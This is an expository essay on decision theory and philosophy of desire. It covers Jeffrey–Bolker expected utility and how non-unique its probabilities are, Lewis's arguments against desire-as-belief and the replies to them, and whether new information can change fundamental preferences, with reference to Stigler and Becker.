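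When preferences are about propositions, the agent has beliefs and desires about the same things, and the value of nearly every proposition depends partly on what the agent believes.

### The averaging rule

Let P(A) be the probability of a proposition A and V(A) its desirability, meaning how welcome the news of A would be. If A and B cannot both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] ÷ [P(A) + P(B)]

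The desirability of "A or B" is the average of the desirabilities of A and B, weighted by how likely each is if one of them is true.

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, applies the rule to one of Savage's examples of a consequence, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp and drown. Suppose that swimming without cramp has a desirability of 10, surviving a cramp has 0, and drowning has −1,000. If the swimmer thinks 1% of cramps are fatal, swimming with cramp has a desirability of 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −10. If the chance of cramp is 5%, the swim has a desirability of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9. If the swimmer then reads that 10% of cramps are fatal, the desirability of swimming with cramp falls to −100 and that of the swim falls to 4.5, although the swimmer dreads drowning as much as before.

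Savage treated the swim as having a fixed value. In Jeffrey's theory, its value depends on the agent's beliefs, as does the value of any proposition that leaves open something the agent cares about. The theory therefore has no distinction between desirability and expected desirability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. But the desirability of a proposition that describes a single possible world in every detail does not depend on any probability, because the proposition can come true in only one way and there is nothing to average.

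The theory can be built with or without such propositions. The mathematician Ethan Bolker, who supplied its axioms, assumed that every proposition can be divided into more specific ones without end, so in his version the value of every proposition depends on belief. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) uses this framework for agents who are still working out what they value, because it lets them keep dividing a coarse proposition as their understanding improves. The assumption is less convenient for welfare economics. Some economists want social policy to follow people's preferences about outcomes but not their preferences about risky prospects, which may rest on false beliefs. Broome, who once argued for this approach, objects that it requires outcomes whose value does not depend on belief, and that there may be none. He considers the objection strong but not conclusive, since complete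 possible worlds might be such outcomes.

The averaging rule also gives the same answer however the agent divides up the possibilities. The swimmer could consider the weather instead of cramp and still arrive at 9, provided the probabilities and desirabilities were consistent. Savage's formula is reliable only if the states and acts together determine everything the agent cares about. *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (Joyce, 2000) argues that every decision theory needs Jeffrey's more flexible rule, because nobody making an everyday decision can list states in that much detail.

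Treating acts as news has a well-known drawback. Suppose two selfish twins who think alike must each choose to be nice or nasty. If both are nice they get 5 each, and if both are nasty they get 1 each. If only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. If a twin is 90% sure that the other will make the same choice, being nice has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and being nasty has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Yet each twin gets more by being nasty, whatever the other does. Most decision theorists conclude that Jeffrey's theory treats evidence of a good result as if it were a cause of one. A twin would still be pleased to learn that they were going to be nice, though. Broome and Joyce both accept the objection to the theory as a guide to action, but defend it as an account of how beliefs and desires fit together.

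### Finding beliefs without bets

Since Jeffrey's agent does not rank bets, an observer has to infer its probabilities from its preferences between propositions. Suppose A and B each have a desirability of 0, C has a desirability of 10, and no two of them can be true together. If A and C each have a probability of 0.1, "A or C" has a desirability of (0.1 × 10) ÷ 0.2 = 5. If B has a probability of 0.3, "B or C" has a desirability of only (0.1 × 10) ÷ 0.4 = 2.5, because C is less likely to be the one that is true. An agent who prefers "A or C" to "B or C" must therefore think that A is less likely than B.

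Bolker's impartiality axiom requires this test for equal probability to give the same result for A and B whichever third proposition the observer uses. Savage's P4 imposes a similar requirement on bets with different prizes. But the test compares only equally welcome propositions, so it does not directly show whether the agent thinks a very good event is likelier than a very bad one.

### Two descriptions of one ranking

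Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, presents two theorems. According to the first, preferences that satisfy the axioms can always be described by a probability function and a desirability function that obey the averaging rule. The second states how many such descriptions there are. Give desirability 0 to a proposition that is certain to be true, such as "it rains or it doesn't". Then P and V can be replaced by

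P′ = P × (cV + 1)  and  V′ = aV ÷ (cV + 1)

without changing the ranking of any two propositions. Here a is any positive number, and c is any number that keeps cV + 1 above zero for every proposition.

To see why this works, let W be P × V. By the averaging rule, the W of "A or B" is the W of A plus the W of B, so W is additive, like probability. The new probability P′ equals P + cW, so it is additive too, and it still gives the certain proposition a probability of 1, because W is 0 there. P′ × V′ equals aW, so the new pair obeys the averaging rule. As long as cV + 1 is positive, V′ is higher whenever V is higher, so the order stays the same.

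In a simple example, one good cell and one bad cell together cover every possibility. Each has a probability of 1/2, and their desirabilities are 1 and −1. With a = 1 and c = 0.5, the factor cV + 1 is 1.5 for the good cell and 0.5 for the bad one. Multiplying the probabilities by this factor gives 3/4 and 1/4, and dividing the desirabilities by it gives 2/3 and −2. The average over both cells is still 0, because ¾ × ⅔ − ¼ × 2 = 0.

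With only two levels of desirability, the new desirabilities are just the old ones with a different zero and unit, so all that has really changed is the belief. A third cell shows how a change in belief can offset a change in desire:

| Cell | Probability, first description | Desirability, first description | Probability, second description | Desirability, second description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
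| Good | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Middling | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Bad | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |

In both descriptions, the agent is indifferent between hearing "middling" and hearing "good or bad". In the first, this is because good and bad are equally likely and middling is halfway between them in desirability. In the second, good is three times as likely as bad, but bad is three times as far from middling. The beliefs of one description cannot be combined with the desires of the other. For example, with the second description's probabilities (1/2 for good and 1/6 for bad) and the first's desirabilities (1 for good and −1 for bad), "good or bad" would be worth 0.5, and the agent would prefer it to "middling", which is worth 0.

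Savage's framework leaves more freedom than this once state-dependent utilities are allowed, because any positive probabilities would then fit the same preferences. In Jeffrey's framework, apart from the zero and unit of desirability, only c can vary, and propositions with a desirability of 0 keep their probabilities. Savage's own theorem, which assumes state-independent utilities, leaves no freedom in the probabilities. Bolker and Jeffrey explained the difference by pointing out that Savage's agent also has preferences about impossible acts, which help to fix the probabilities and which Jeffrey's agent lacks.

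### When the freedom disappears

In the three-cell example, c can be anything between −1 and 1, so the probability of the good cell can be anything between 0 and 2/3. More extreme possibilities would narrow the range. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.49 to each of two ordinary cells worth 1 and −1, and 0.01 to each of two remote cells worth 100 and −100. Then c must lie between −0.01 and 0.01, or one of the remote cells would have a negative probability. This means the probability of the ordinary good cell can vary only from about 0.485 to 0.495, though each remote cell could still have any probability between 0 and 0.02.

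If there is no limit to how good or how bad propositions can be, c must be 0 and the probabilities are unique. Any negative c would make cV + 1 negative for some sufficiently good proposition, and any positive c would do the same for some sufficiently bad one. Desirabilities that are unlimited in only one direction do not make the probabilities unique. Broome points out that a suitable c can always convert them into limited ones, so they need not mean that the agent wants anything extremely strongly.

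It is doubtful whether a rational agent could have preferences with no upper or lower limit. Joyce thinks not, because of the St Petersburg paradox, in which a coin-tossing game has infinite expected utility because its prizes double each time their probability halves. Broome replies that the game requires assigning chosen probabilities to the prizes, which Jeffrey's theory never does. But he also finds it unclear what unlimited preferences would be like, and thinks it would be a large coincidence if everybody had them.

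### Rotating probability into value

Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski picture this result geometrically. They draw each proposition as an arrow from the origin, with its probability P as the horizontal coordinate and W, its probability times its desirability, as the vertical one. Joining two incompatible propositions with "or" means adding their arrows. A proposition's desirability is the slope of its arrow, so the agent prefers propositions whose arrows point more steeply upwards.

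The ranking depends only on the order of the arrows' directions. Rotating, slanting or stretching the whole picture keeps that order, as long as every arrow still points to the right. But these changes alter the coordinates, so what counted as value can now count partly as probability. If some arrows point almost straight up and others almost straight down, any rotation would tip one of them past the vertical and make its probability negative. Bolker describes the same two cases in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, one where only a single direction in the plane can represent probability and one where a whole range of directions can.

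Demski gives the example of a traveller choosing between two paths. In one world, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In the other, left leads to a swamp and right to a pleasant village. The worlds are equally likely, but more is at stake in the first, so the traveller does best to go left. If the picture is rotated by 30 degrees, the traveller's beliefs look peculiar. Going left now lowers the probability of the golden-city world from 1/2 to about 1/4, and going right raises it to about 0.69. Left is still better, because the golden city has become so much more desirable.

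Demski thinks the geometry suggests that probability and utility have no meaning apart from each other. Probabilities might then measure how much an agent cares about what happens in each world, instead of how likely the agent thinks that world is.

### Adding beliefs as a second starting point

Joyce responds by describing the agent with two rankings instead of trying to derive beliefs from preferences. One ranks propositions by how welcome they would be, and the other by how confident the agent is in them. The confidence ranking has its own axioms. For instance, the agent can compare any two propositions, and the comparisons are transitive. If Z is incompatible with both X and Y, the agent is more confident in "X or Z" than in "Y or Z" exactly when they are more confident in X than in Y. The mathematician Cesáreo Villegas proved in 1964 that, given some technical conditions, exactly one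 probability function fits such a ranking.

Joyce then requires the two rankings to agree wherever preferences reveal a belief, as in the dilution test. This gives a unique probability function and fixes the desirabilities except for their zero and unit. In the three-cell example, the probability of the good cell is (1 + c)/3 and that of the bad cell is (1 − c)/3. If the agent is equally confident in both, c must be 0, and the first description is right. If the agent's confidence ranking instead gives the good cell a probability of 1/2, c is 0.5 and the second description is right.

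Joyce shows that in Jeffrey's theory, an agent can have rational preferences without having beliefs that obey the laws of probability, which many decision theorists had hoped to show was impossible. When preferences are bounded, they leave some comparisons of likelihood open, and an agent could fill these in incoherently, for example by thinking both that X is likelier than Y and that not-X is likelier than not-Y. The laws of belief therefore need their own justification. Joyce thinks Savage's theory does no better, and calls the way such theories achieve uniqueness "mostly smoke and mirrors", since they assume preferences that no reasonable agent need have.

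*A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Joyce's 1999 book, extends the repair to beliefs and preferences under a supposition, such as what the agent would want if it rained. Under one of its axioms, supposing something never changes the agent's desires for fully described worlds. This is close to the claim that learning does not change utility, which the philosopher Richard Bradley's rule for changing desires does not assume.

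### Is the split a convention?

One conclusion from Bolker's theorem is that the line between belief and desire is partly conventional. Such a convention would differ from the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which never affects which of two days was hotter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* use Villegas's work to show that when preferences fail to fix a single probability function, they also fail to fix which propositions the agent thinks are likelier. In the three-cell example, the two descriptions differ on whether the agent expects good news more than bad. That seems like a fact about the agent, and it would affect what surprises them and what they tell a friend.

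The other conclusion is that preferences alone contain too little information to describe a mind. Joyce's example is a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire. This person has no preferences from which anyone could infer beliefs, but can still think that some events are unlikely. A strict behaviourist would deny that these beliefs exist, but cannot easily use Jeffrey's theory, because it includes preferences between propositions that nobody can choose to make true, such as rain tomorrow and a mild winter. Anyone who accepts those preferences as evidence has little reason to reject the agent's judgements of likelihood.

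The second conclusion is better supported, but it leaves the practical problem of finding out what the confidence ranking is. Elliott (2024), in *Measurement of Subjective Probability*, distinguishes between methods that start from comparisons of confidence and methods that rely on how beliefs and desires together produce choices. People asked how confident they are may answer carelessly or dishonestly, and paying them for accuracy brings back Mr Smith's difficulty. *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997) instead looks for the missing information in people's attitudes to conditional information.

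Jeffrey welcomed the lack of uniqueness. According to Joyce's biographical entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, he thought that most beliefs and desires are imprecise, and that a set of probability–desirability pairs describes them better than a single pair. He also held that the probabilities in such a set cannot be detached from the desirabilities, as the failed combination in the three-cell example illustrates. People's opinions surely are imprecise, and someone who can say only that good is at least as likely as bad would restrict c to zero or above without fixing its value. But the range that Bolker's theorem allows is a poor measure of that imprecision, because it depends on how extreme the agent's desirabilities are. Someone with exact opinions but no extreme desires would have a wide range of permitted probabilities. The range could be narrow for someone with vague opinions who dreaded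 an unlikely catastrophe and longed for an equally unlikely paradise.

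## Could a desire be a belief about what is good?

In Jeffrey's theory, agents believe and desire the same propositions, so a desire for one proposition might turn out to be a belief in another. Perhaps wanting rain is just believing that rain would be good. The desire-as-belief thesis makes this idea exact. It holds that a rational agent desires a proposition A precisely as much as the agent believes A to be good:

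V(A) = P(A is good)

If a desire is a belief about what is good, someone who is 70% sure that rain would be good desires rain to degree 0.7. This requires measuring desirability on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 for something the agent is certain is good and 0 for something the agent is certain is not. "Good" can mean morally good, good for the agent, or whatever would satisfy the agent, since the mathematics is the same.

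If desires are beliefs about what is good, then a full list of an agent's beliefs determines the agent's desires. This thesis also conflicts with Hume's claim that a person who would let the whole world be destroyed to avoid a scratched finger need not be unreasonable. On this view, that preference would reflect beliefs about what is good, and those beliefs could be false or badly supported.

In *Desire as belief* (1999, first published in 1988), Lewis imagines a philosophy department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is the voter's old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. The voter reluctantly votes for Meane, believing that this would be good all things considered, so a belief seems to have overcome every desire. Lewis, who defends the Humean view that only desires move people to act, replies that some desires are cold. The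 voter feels no enthusiasm for Meane but has a cold desire to hire the best candidate. An opponent can then ask whether this cold desire is just the voter's belief about what would be good, and Lewis set out to prove that it cannot be.

### Lewis's argument

*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) restates the simplest version of the proof, which comes from Lewis's second paper, published in 1996. Besides the thesis itself, the proof assumes invariance, meaning that learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. In the argument below, V* stands for desirability after the agent has learned A.

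- By the thesis, V(A) = P(A is good).
- The thesis must still hold after the agent learns A, so V*(A) = P(A is good | A).
- By invariance, V*(A) = V(A).
- Therefore P(A is good | A) = P(A is good).

The last line means that A and "A is good" are independent, so learning that A is true gives no evidence about whether it is good. An agent's probabilities may happen to satisfy this condition, but learning more can make the two dependent. Suppose the voter starts by giving equal probability to the four combinations of "Meane gets the job" and "it would be good for Meane to get the job". A trusted colleague who has seen the result then tells the voter only that the two are not both true.

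| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and it is good | 1/4 | 0 |
| Meane gets the job, and it is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane does not get the job, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane does not get the job, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| **Probability that Meane's getting the job is good** | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| **The same probability, given that Meane gets the job** | 1/2 | 0 |

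Before the news, both probabilities in the bottom rows are 1/2, so the thesis and invariance agree. After it, the voter's desire for Meane to get the job is 1/3 under the thesis. If the voter then learned that Meane had got the job, that desire would fall to 0 under the thesis, but invariance requires it to stay the same. The same conflict would arise if the colleague had instead revealed that at least one of the two propositions was true, because the probabilities would then have been 2/3 and 1/2.

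Lewis rejected the thesis because the alternative was to give up the standard rule for learning from evidence. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that the gap between the two probabilities can be large in either direction, so the argument also defeats the weaker claims that desire is roughly equal to the belief or proportional to it.

### Does learning that something is true make it less desirable?

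Lewis's reason for assuming invariance starts from Jeffrey's rule, which sets the value of A by averaging the values of the ways A could come true, weighted by their probabilities given A. Learning A doesn't change those weights, so the average can change only if the value of some fully described possibility changes. Lewis thought this impossible, because a full description includes what is good. His example is a world where pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer horribly. He would value that world highly, even though he thought it was almost certainly not the real one.

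Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, argue that invariance contradicts the theory Lewis was using. On the usual reading, a proposition's desirability is its value as news, so a proposition that is certain to be true has a desirability of 0. Take a patient with an even chance of surviving an operation, and suppose survival is 100 points better than death. News of survival has a desirability of 50 and news of death −50, which average to 0. If survival becomes 99% likely, the figures are 1 and −99. Once the patient is certain to survive, the desirability of survival has fallen from 50 to 0, even though the proposition is the same.

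They also object that Lewis's defence needs possibilities described so fully that each includes a claim about its own goodness. Someone can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without having a view on whether it would be good for rain to be good.

How damaging this is depends on the scale. In the patient's case, the zero point moved but the gap between survival and death stayed at 100 points. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, restates Lewis's argument while holding fixed the value of each fully described outcome, and on that scale invariance follows directly from the averaging rule. Bradley and Stefánsson consider this a non-standard way to read Jeffrey, but it is coherent, and a defender of the thesis needs an answer to it.

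Rejecting invariance blocks Lewis's proof, but the thesis still needs repair on the news scale, where every proposition has the same desirability once the agent is certain of it. If desire equals the belief that something is good, a person who has just learned of a wonderful event and a person who has just learned of a dreadful one must be equally confident that what happened was good. That is absurd if "good" keeps its meaning.

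### Broome's expected goodness

The thesis also wrongly equates how sure someone is that a thing is good with how good they think it is. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard and will drown without help. You are 99% sure that Ann's survival would be good, and you think saving both friends is about twice as desirable as saving only Ann. According to the thesis, Ann's survival has a desirability of 0.99, so you would have to be about 198% sure that it would be good for both to survive. To avoid this, your confidence that Ann's survival would be good could be no more than about a half. With six friends in the water, it could be no more than about a sixth.

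This objection does not rely on invariance, and the natural response is to allow degrees of goodness. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person desires something as much as the goodness they expect from it. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the possible degrees of goodness, then

V(A) = g₁ × P(the world is good to degree g₁ | A) + g₂ × P(the world is good to degree g₂ | A) + …

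Suppose you are 99% confident that a world where only Ann survives is good to degree 10, and 99% confident that a world where both survive is good to degree 20. In each case, you think there is a 1% chance that the degree is 0. The desirabilities are then 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 and 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, so you want the second outcome twice as much even though you are equally confident in both judgements.

Broome avoids Lewis's argument because his probabilities are already conditional on A, so learning A does not change them. Degrees of goodness alone would not have been enough, since Lewis extended his argument to cover them. The hiring case shows this if we replace "it would be good for Meane to get the job" with "things turn out well", and let goodness have only two degrees, 0 and 1. After the colleague's news, the probability that things turn out well given that Meane gets the job is 0. The voter's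 desire is therefore also 0, and it stays at 0 when the voter learns that Meane has got the job.

Broome thinks Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept this equation. They would still disagree about what makes a world good, since a Humean thinks people's desires ultimately determine it. Bradley and Stefánsson show that the two sides can agree so easily because the equation is just Jeffrey's averaging rule once possible worlds are sorted by how desirable the agent finds them. It becomes a real constraint on desire only if goodness is something other than the agent's own ranking.

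Broome's proposal also gives up part of the original idea. In the hiring case, the voter seemed to be moved by the belief that hiring Meane would be good. Broome's equation instead uses beliefs about how good the whole world would be and combines them into an expectation. Williams grants that this is enough if only judgements about complete outcomes have to motivate, but thinks it natural to want more, such as an account of how someone is moved by believing that giving this money to charity is good.

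We cannot recover that belief by defining "hiring Meane would be good" as the proposition whose probability always equals the probability of a good outcome given that Meane gets the job. Lewis showed in 1976 that, trivial cases aside, there is no such proposition. Suppose the voter thinks a good outcome is 80% likely if Meane gets the job and 50% likely overall. The proposition, X, should then have a probability of 0.8. If the voter learned that the outcome was good, X would have a probability of 1, because a good outcome would then be certain whoever got the job. If the voter learned that the outcome was not good, X would have a probability of 0. The present probability of X has to be the average of the two, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, not 0.8.

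Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, nevertheless argues that anyone who accepts the desire-as-belief thesis must treat "A is good" as a disguised conditional of this kind. It is trivially good that something good happens, so the thesis gives "something good happens" a desirability of 1 and its denial 0. With invariance, the averaging rule implies that the desirability of A equals the probability that something good happens given A. On this reading, A and "A is good" can never become dependent, and the table above is wrong about the voter's beliefs. Campbell admits that Lewis could appeal to the 1976 result, but replies that this would be a different argument and that the result is controversial. A defender of the thesis still has to explain what is wrong with that result.

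### Desire as the value of what an act would cause

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, suggest that Lewis chose the wrong measure of desire. In causal decision theory, an act's value depends on what it would bring about, not on what it is evidence for. Lewis accepted that theory for choosing acts but kept Jeffrey's measure for desirability. Byrne and Hájek argue that the causal measure would let the anti-Humean escape Lewis's refutation. They offer two other replies, that the refutation may apply only to impossibly idealised agents and that decision theory may be unable to express what anti-Humeans believe.

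The causal measure violates invariance even when the value of every outcome is fixed. In the earlier example, two twins must each be nice or nasty. If one twin thinks the other is equally likely to be either, being nasty has a causal value of 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 4. If that twin then learns that they themselves will be nasty, they become 90% sure that the other will be too, and the causal value of being nasty falls to 1.6, as it did in Jeffrey's theory.

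Williams answers that Lewis's argument works again if we replace learning A with supposing that A were the case. Supposing A a second time changes nothing, so the causal value of A is the same before and after supposing it. The thesis then implies that supposing A cannot change the probability that A is good. If an agent is certain how outcomes depend causally on acts, supposing A and learning A lead to the same probabilities, so the agent must treat A and "A is good" as independent. The colleague's news breaks this independence, as before. Williams gives a parallel argument for agents who know the objective chances.

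One version of causal decision theory does avoid the problem. It weights outcomes by the probability of statements such as "if Meane got the job, things would go well", and it reads "A is good" as a statement of that form. Williams thinks this version gives terrible advice. For example, a devil offers you two sweets for tossing a fair coin a billion times, but if every toss lands heads, you go to hell instead. If you refuse to play, you get one sweet. On some theories of such "if" statements, it is true that the coin would not land heads every time if you played. The decision theory then gives hell no weight and recommends playing, even though the small chance of hell outweighs the extra sweet.

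The example relies on particular theories of what "would" means, as Williams acknowledges. But any version that departs from the known chances faces similar cases, and any version that follows them faces Lewis's argument. The causal measure also doesn't solve the problem of Ann and Bob. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that rescuing both would still be worth about twice as much as rescuing one, while confidence that a rescue is good cannot double from 99%.

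### Keeping facts and values apart

Williams's own doubt about Lewis's proof concerns what a person can learn. The colleague's news was neither purely about who got the job nor purely about what would be good. Bradley and List block the proof by separating these two subjects. They treat each possibility as a factual state paired with an evaluative state, and multiply the probabilities of the two states to get the probability of the pair. The voter's original position fits this pattern, since each combination has a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼. If the voter then learns only facts, the probabilities of the evaluative states do not change, so the desire-as-belief thesis and invariance can both hold before and after learning.

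This is a counterexample to Lewis's claim that the thesis leads to contradiction except in trivial cases, but it covers few of the things people want. Whether it would be good to hire Meane depends on facts, such as how Meane treats students, so a report of bullying ought to lower the voter's confidence that the appointment would be good. Bradley and List accept that the goodness of some factual propositions is not a purely evaluative matter. They think the least objectionable form of the thesis applies only to complete factual descriptions of the world, which leave no such facts to discover. For anything less specific, how strongly a person desires it may differ from how confident they are that it is good.

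They do not claim that facts and values can always be kept separate in a person's beliefs, and they say invariance is no longer plausible where the two are correlated. Their example is an athlete who is poor at sprinting but good at the high jump, and so prefers worlds in which jumping counts for more in judging athletic ability. If the athlete learned that they would sprint well after all, they might prefer worlds in which jumping counts for less. One can consistently keep the thesis by denying such correlations or by giving up invariance. A Humean can accept both the correlations and invariance by giving up the thesis.

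### When "good" depends on who is judging

Lewis's proof assumes that "A is good" expresses the same proposition before and after the agent learns something. Hájek and Pettit drop that assumption. On some ethical theories, calling something good means reporting one's own approval of it, so the words express different propositions for different people, or for one person at different times. In the hiring case, 1/3 and 0 are both probabilities of what "it would be good for Meane to get the job" meant before the colleague's news. After the news, the same words may express a different proposition, whose probability does match the voter's desire.

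Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it "too easy". For almost any degree of desire, some proposition has the same probability, but this match alone does not make the proposition a claim about goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that established ethical theories supply the connection. But if "good" means "approved of by me", a belief that something is good is a belief about one's own attitudes, and a Humean can accept that such a belief accompanies desire.

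Such theories also make disagreement hard to explain. If one voter calls Meane's appointment good and another denies it, each has reported an attitude, so both reports can be true. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume they have similar minds can treat a difference in approval as a sign that one of them is mistaken.

They have a better case with "right". Many philosophers think that the right act is the one with the highest expected goodness by the agent's own probabilities, and on that view, which acts count as right changes as the agent learns. Two people with different information can still argue usefully about whether an act is right. But people who know their own probabilities could often work out for certain whether an act is right in this sense. Their degree of belief that it is right would then be 1 or 0, whereas desires come in many strengths.

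Bradley and Stefánsson use a milder shift to fit Broome's equation to the news scale. When the patient becomes certain of surviving, the worlds in which they survive move from "good to degree 50" to "good to degree 0". Those worlds are still better than the ones in which the patient dies, by the same amount as before. Someone who believes in objective goodness can accept this, because the order of the worlds may be objective even if the numbers are not.

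They argue that shifting propositions also allow beliefs about how good A itself is, as long as goodness comes in degrees, because Lewis's 1976 result applies only to fixed propositions. But changing the zero point is not enough, because one could cancel the change by adding the same number of points back to every degree. That would restore a fixed set of propositions and the clash between 0.8 and 0.5. The proposition expressed by "A is good to degree 10" would have to change with the agent's state of mind in some further way, as it does for Hájek and Pettit.

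### What moves the voter?

Rational desire can therefore match expected goodness without contradiction, and Broome's equation states the match with the fewest drawbacks. But the equation does not show whether the desire explains the goodness or the goodness explains the desire. One voter might study the candidates' work, conclude that appointing Meane would be good, and come to want it for that reason. Another might want Meane appointed from the start and then decide that the appointment would be good. Both voters could have the same probabilities and desirabilities and satisfy the equation.

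Bradley and Stefánsson therefore treat the thesis as a claim about what rationality requires, not about what desires are or what motivates ordinary people. A Humean can agree that rational people want what they believe to be good. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu defends a version of Humeanism made up of two psychological claims, that action always requires a desire and that reasoning can change a desire only if it starts from another desire. Neither claim follows from Broome's equation or conflicts with it.

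Philosophers who think that desires are beliefs must argue for this on other grounds. According to Gregory (2022), to desire something is to believe that one has a reason to bring it about. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Gregory sets Lewis's proof aside and considers everyday cases, such as Sally, who knows that she has good reasons to quit smoking but carries on. Gregory thinks that Sally does want to quit and lacks only the motivation. On this view, a desire has the power to motivate but does not always do so, just as beer can make people drunk but does not always do so. This preserves the claim that desires are beliefs by weakening the link between desire and action, but it leaves open why some beliefs about reasons move people to act and others do not.

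Gregory's main evidence is that desires respond to reasons. Someone who wants to vote Conservative may stop wanting to when shown that there is no good reason to. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, thinks Gregory overestimates how far desires respond to evidence. McCormack prefers the view that a desire resembles a perception in which something appears valuable. An appearance can persist after a person has stopped believing it. For example, a stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

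## Can new beliefs change what a person fundamentally wants?

A voter who learns that there is no good reason to vote Conservative, and so stops wanting to, has a reason for the change. News can also change desires without giving a reason for the change. Suppose a sociable person gets a letter reporting the death of an old friend abroad, and for months afterwards doesn't want to see anyone. The news is a good reason to stop planning a visit to the friend, but it is not evidence about what an evening with the neighbours would be like. If the person liked company for its own sake, the news has changed a fundamental preference without justifying the change.

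Standard decision theory does not allow for this, because it assumes that news changes only the agent's probabilities. What people want after hearing some news should therefore match what they would earlier have wanted on the supposition that it was true. If the sociable person always preferred to be alone when grieving, the letter has only brought about the situation to which that preference applies, which is consistent with the theory. If the person had always wanted friends nearby in a bereavement, and then found that they did not, that would count against the theory. Even this would not be decisive, because the person's tastes may have stayed the same while their belief about how company would feel turned out to be false.

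### Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes

Many economists would look for a mistaken belief of this kind, or for some other change in the person's circumstances, before accepting that a taste had changed. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They thought that economists who attribute behaviour to a change in tastes have stopped explaining it, and that assuming fixed tastes makes economists keep searching for a change in prices, incomes, information or skills. Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody could prove the assumption directly, and asked readers to judge it by how useful it was.

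In their theory, people ultimately want "commodities" rather than the goods they buy, and they produce these commodities for themselves from goods, time and skill. For example, a music lover wants to appreciate music. Listening builds skill, so each hour yields more appreciation than the last. As appreciation takes less time to produce, the listener consumes more of it, even though their taste for it hasn't changed.

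Heroin works the other way round. The user wants euphoria, but each use reduces the euphoria that later doses produce. Suppose one dose yields 10 units of euphoria at first and only 5 after a year. A user who will settle for no less than 8 units now needs 1.6 doses, so heroin use rises by 60% while euphoria falls by a fifth. A user content with 4 units would need only 0.8 of a dose and would cut down. Whether use grows therefore depends on how reluctant the person is to accept less euphoria as the doses become less effective. Stigler and Becker concluded that people become addicted to heroin because their demand responds little to price, whereas most people think addiction is what makes demand respond so little. They inferred that taxing a harmfully addictive drug mainly takes money from addicts and does little to reduce their use.

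Fashion seems a harder case, since a jacket with shoulder pads looks the same when it is in fashion as when it isn't. Stigler and Becker answered that people want social distinction, which clothes provide only if they are new in a way that others will approve of. The jacket therefore loses its value when everyone has one. This resembles the lottery ticket case, where the person wanted the prize all along and learned which ticket would win it.

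The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that advertising creates wants that did not exist before. Stigler and Becker replied that knowledge, "whether real or fancied", is one of the inputs people use to produce commodities such as prestige. If an advertisement convinces a buyer that a necklace confers twice as much prestige as they had thought, the price of a unit of prestige halves for that buyer. On this account, even a false belief changes only what the buyer thinks the money will get them.

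### What it costs to keep tastes fixed

Stigler and Becker showed that addiction can be explained with fixed tastes, but not that addicts' tastes are in fact fixed. On the mentalist view, preferences are states of mind, which presumably depend on the brain. Heroin alters the brain, and so does growing up, so it would be surprising if years of either left every fundamental preference unchanged. This argument will not persuade a behaviourist, because fixed and changing tastes can fit the same choices, and a behaviourist may prefer the fixed-taste account because it is simpler.

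But the fixed-taste account is not obviously simpler. For heroin, it assumes an unobserved commodity, an unobserved capacity for euphoria that declines with use, and demand that responds only weakly to price. Richard Bradley replied to Becker in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009) that the assumptions needed to keep tastes constant may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace, and no better supported by evidence.

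*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) examines the general method behind such accounts. A theorist using this method describes outcomes in enough detail that the agent's preferences between them never change, then treats every apparent change of taste as new information about which outcome an option will lead to. The bereaved person would have had fixed preferences about "company while grieving" and "company while not grieving" all along.

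One problem is that an agent who learns by conditioning must already have given some probability to whatever it comes to believe, so it cannot learn this way about a possibility it has never thought of. Another is that conditioning only rules possibilities out, so it does not easily explain someone who switches back and forth between two preferences as their surroundings change. The modeller would have to add new outcomes for every switch.

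Dietrich and List also describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who refuses to enter a bar because he expects seeing the wine would reverse his preference for staying sober. If his preferences were fixed and only his information could change, he would have no reason to fear what he would choose inside. Their last objection is that the method keeps tastes simple by making the agent's mind implausibly complicated, since the agent must have beliefs and preferences about a vast number of finely described outcomes, including company after every possible kind of loss.

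These objections count against the claim that information explains every change in what people want, but not against looking for such an explanation first. An economist who readily accepted that tastes had changed might never have noticed the role of social distinction in fashion.

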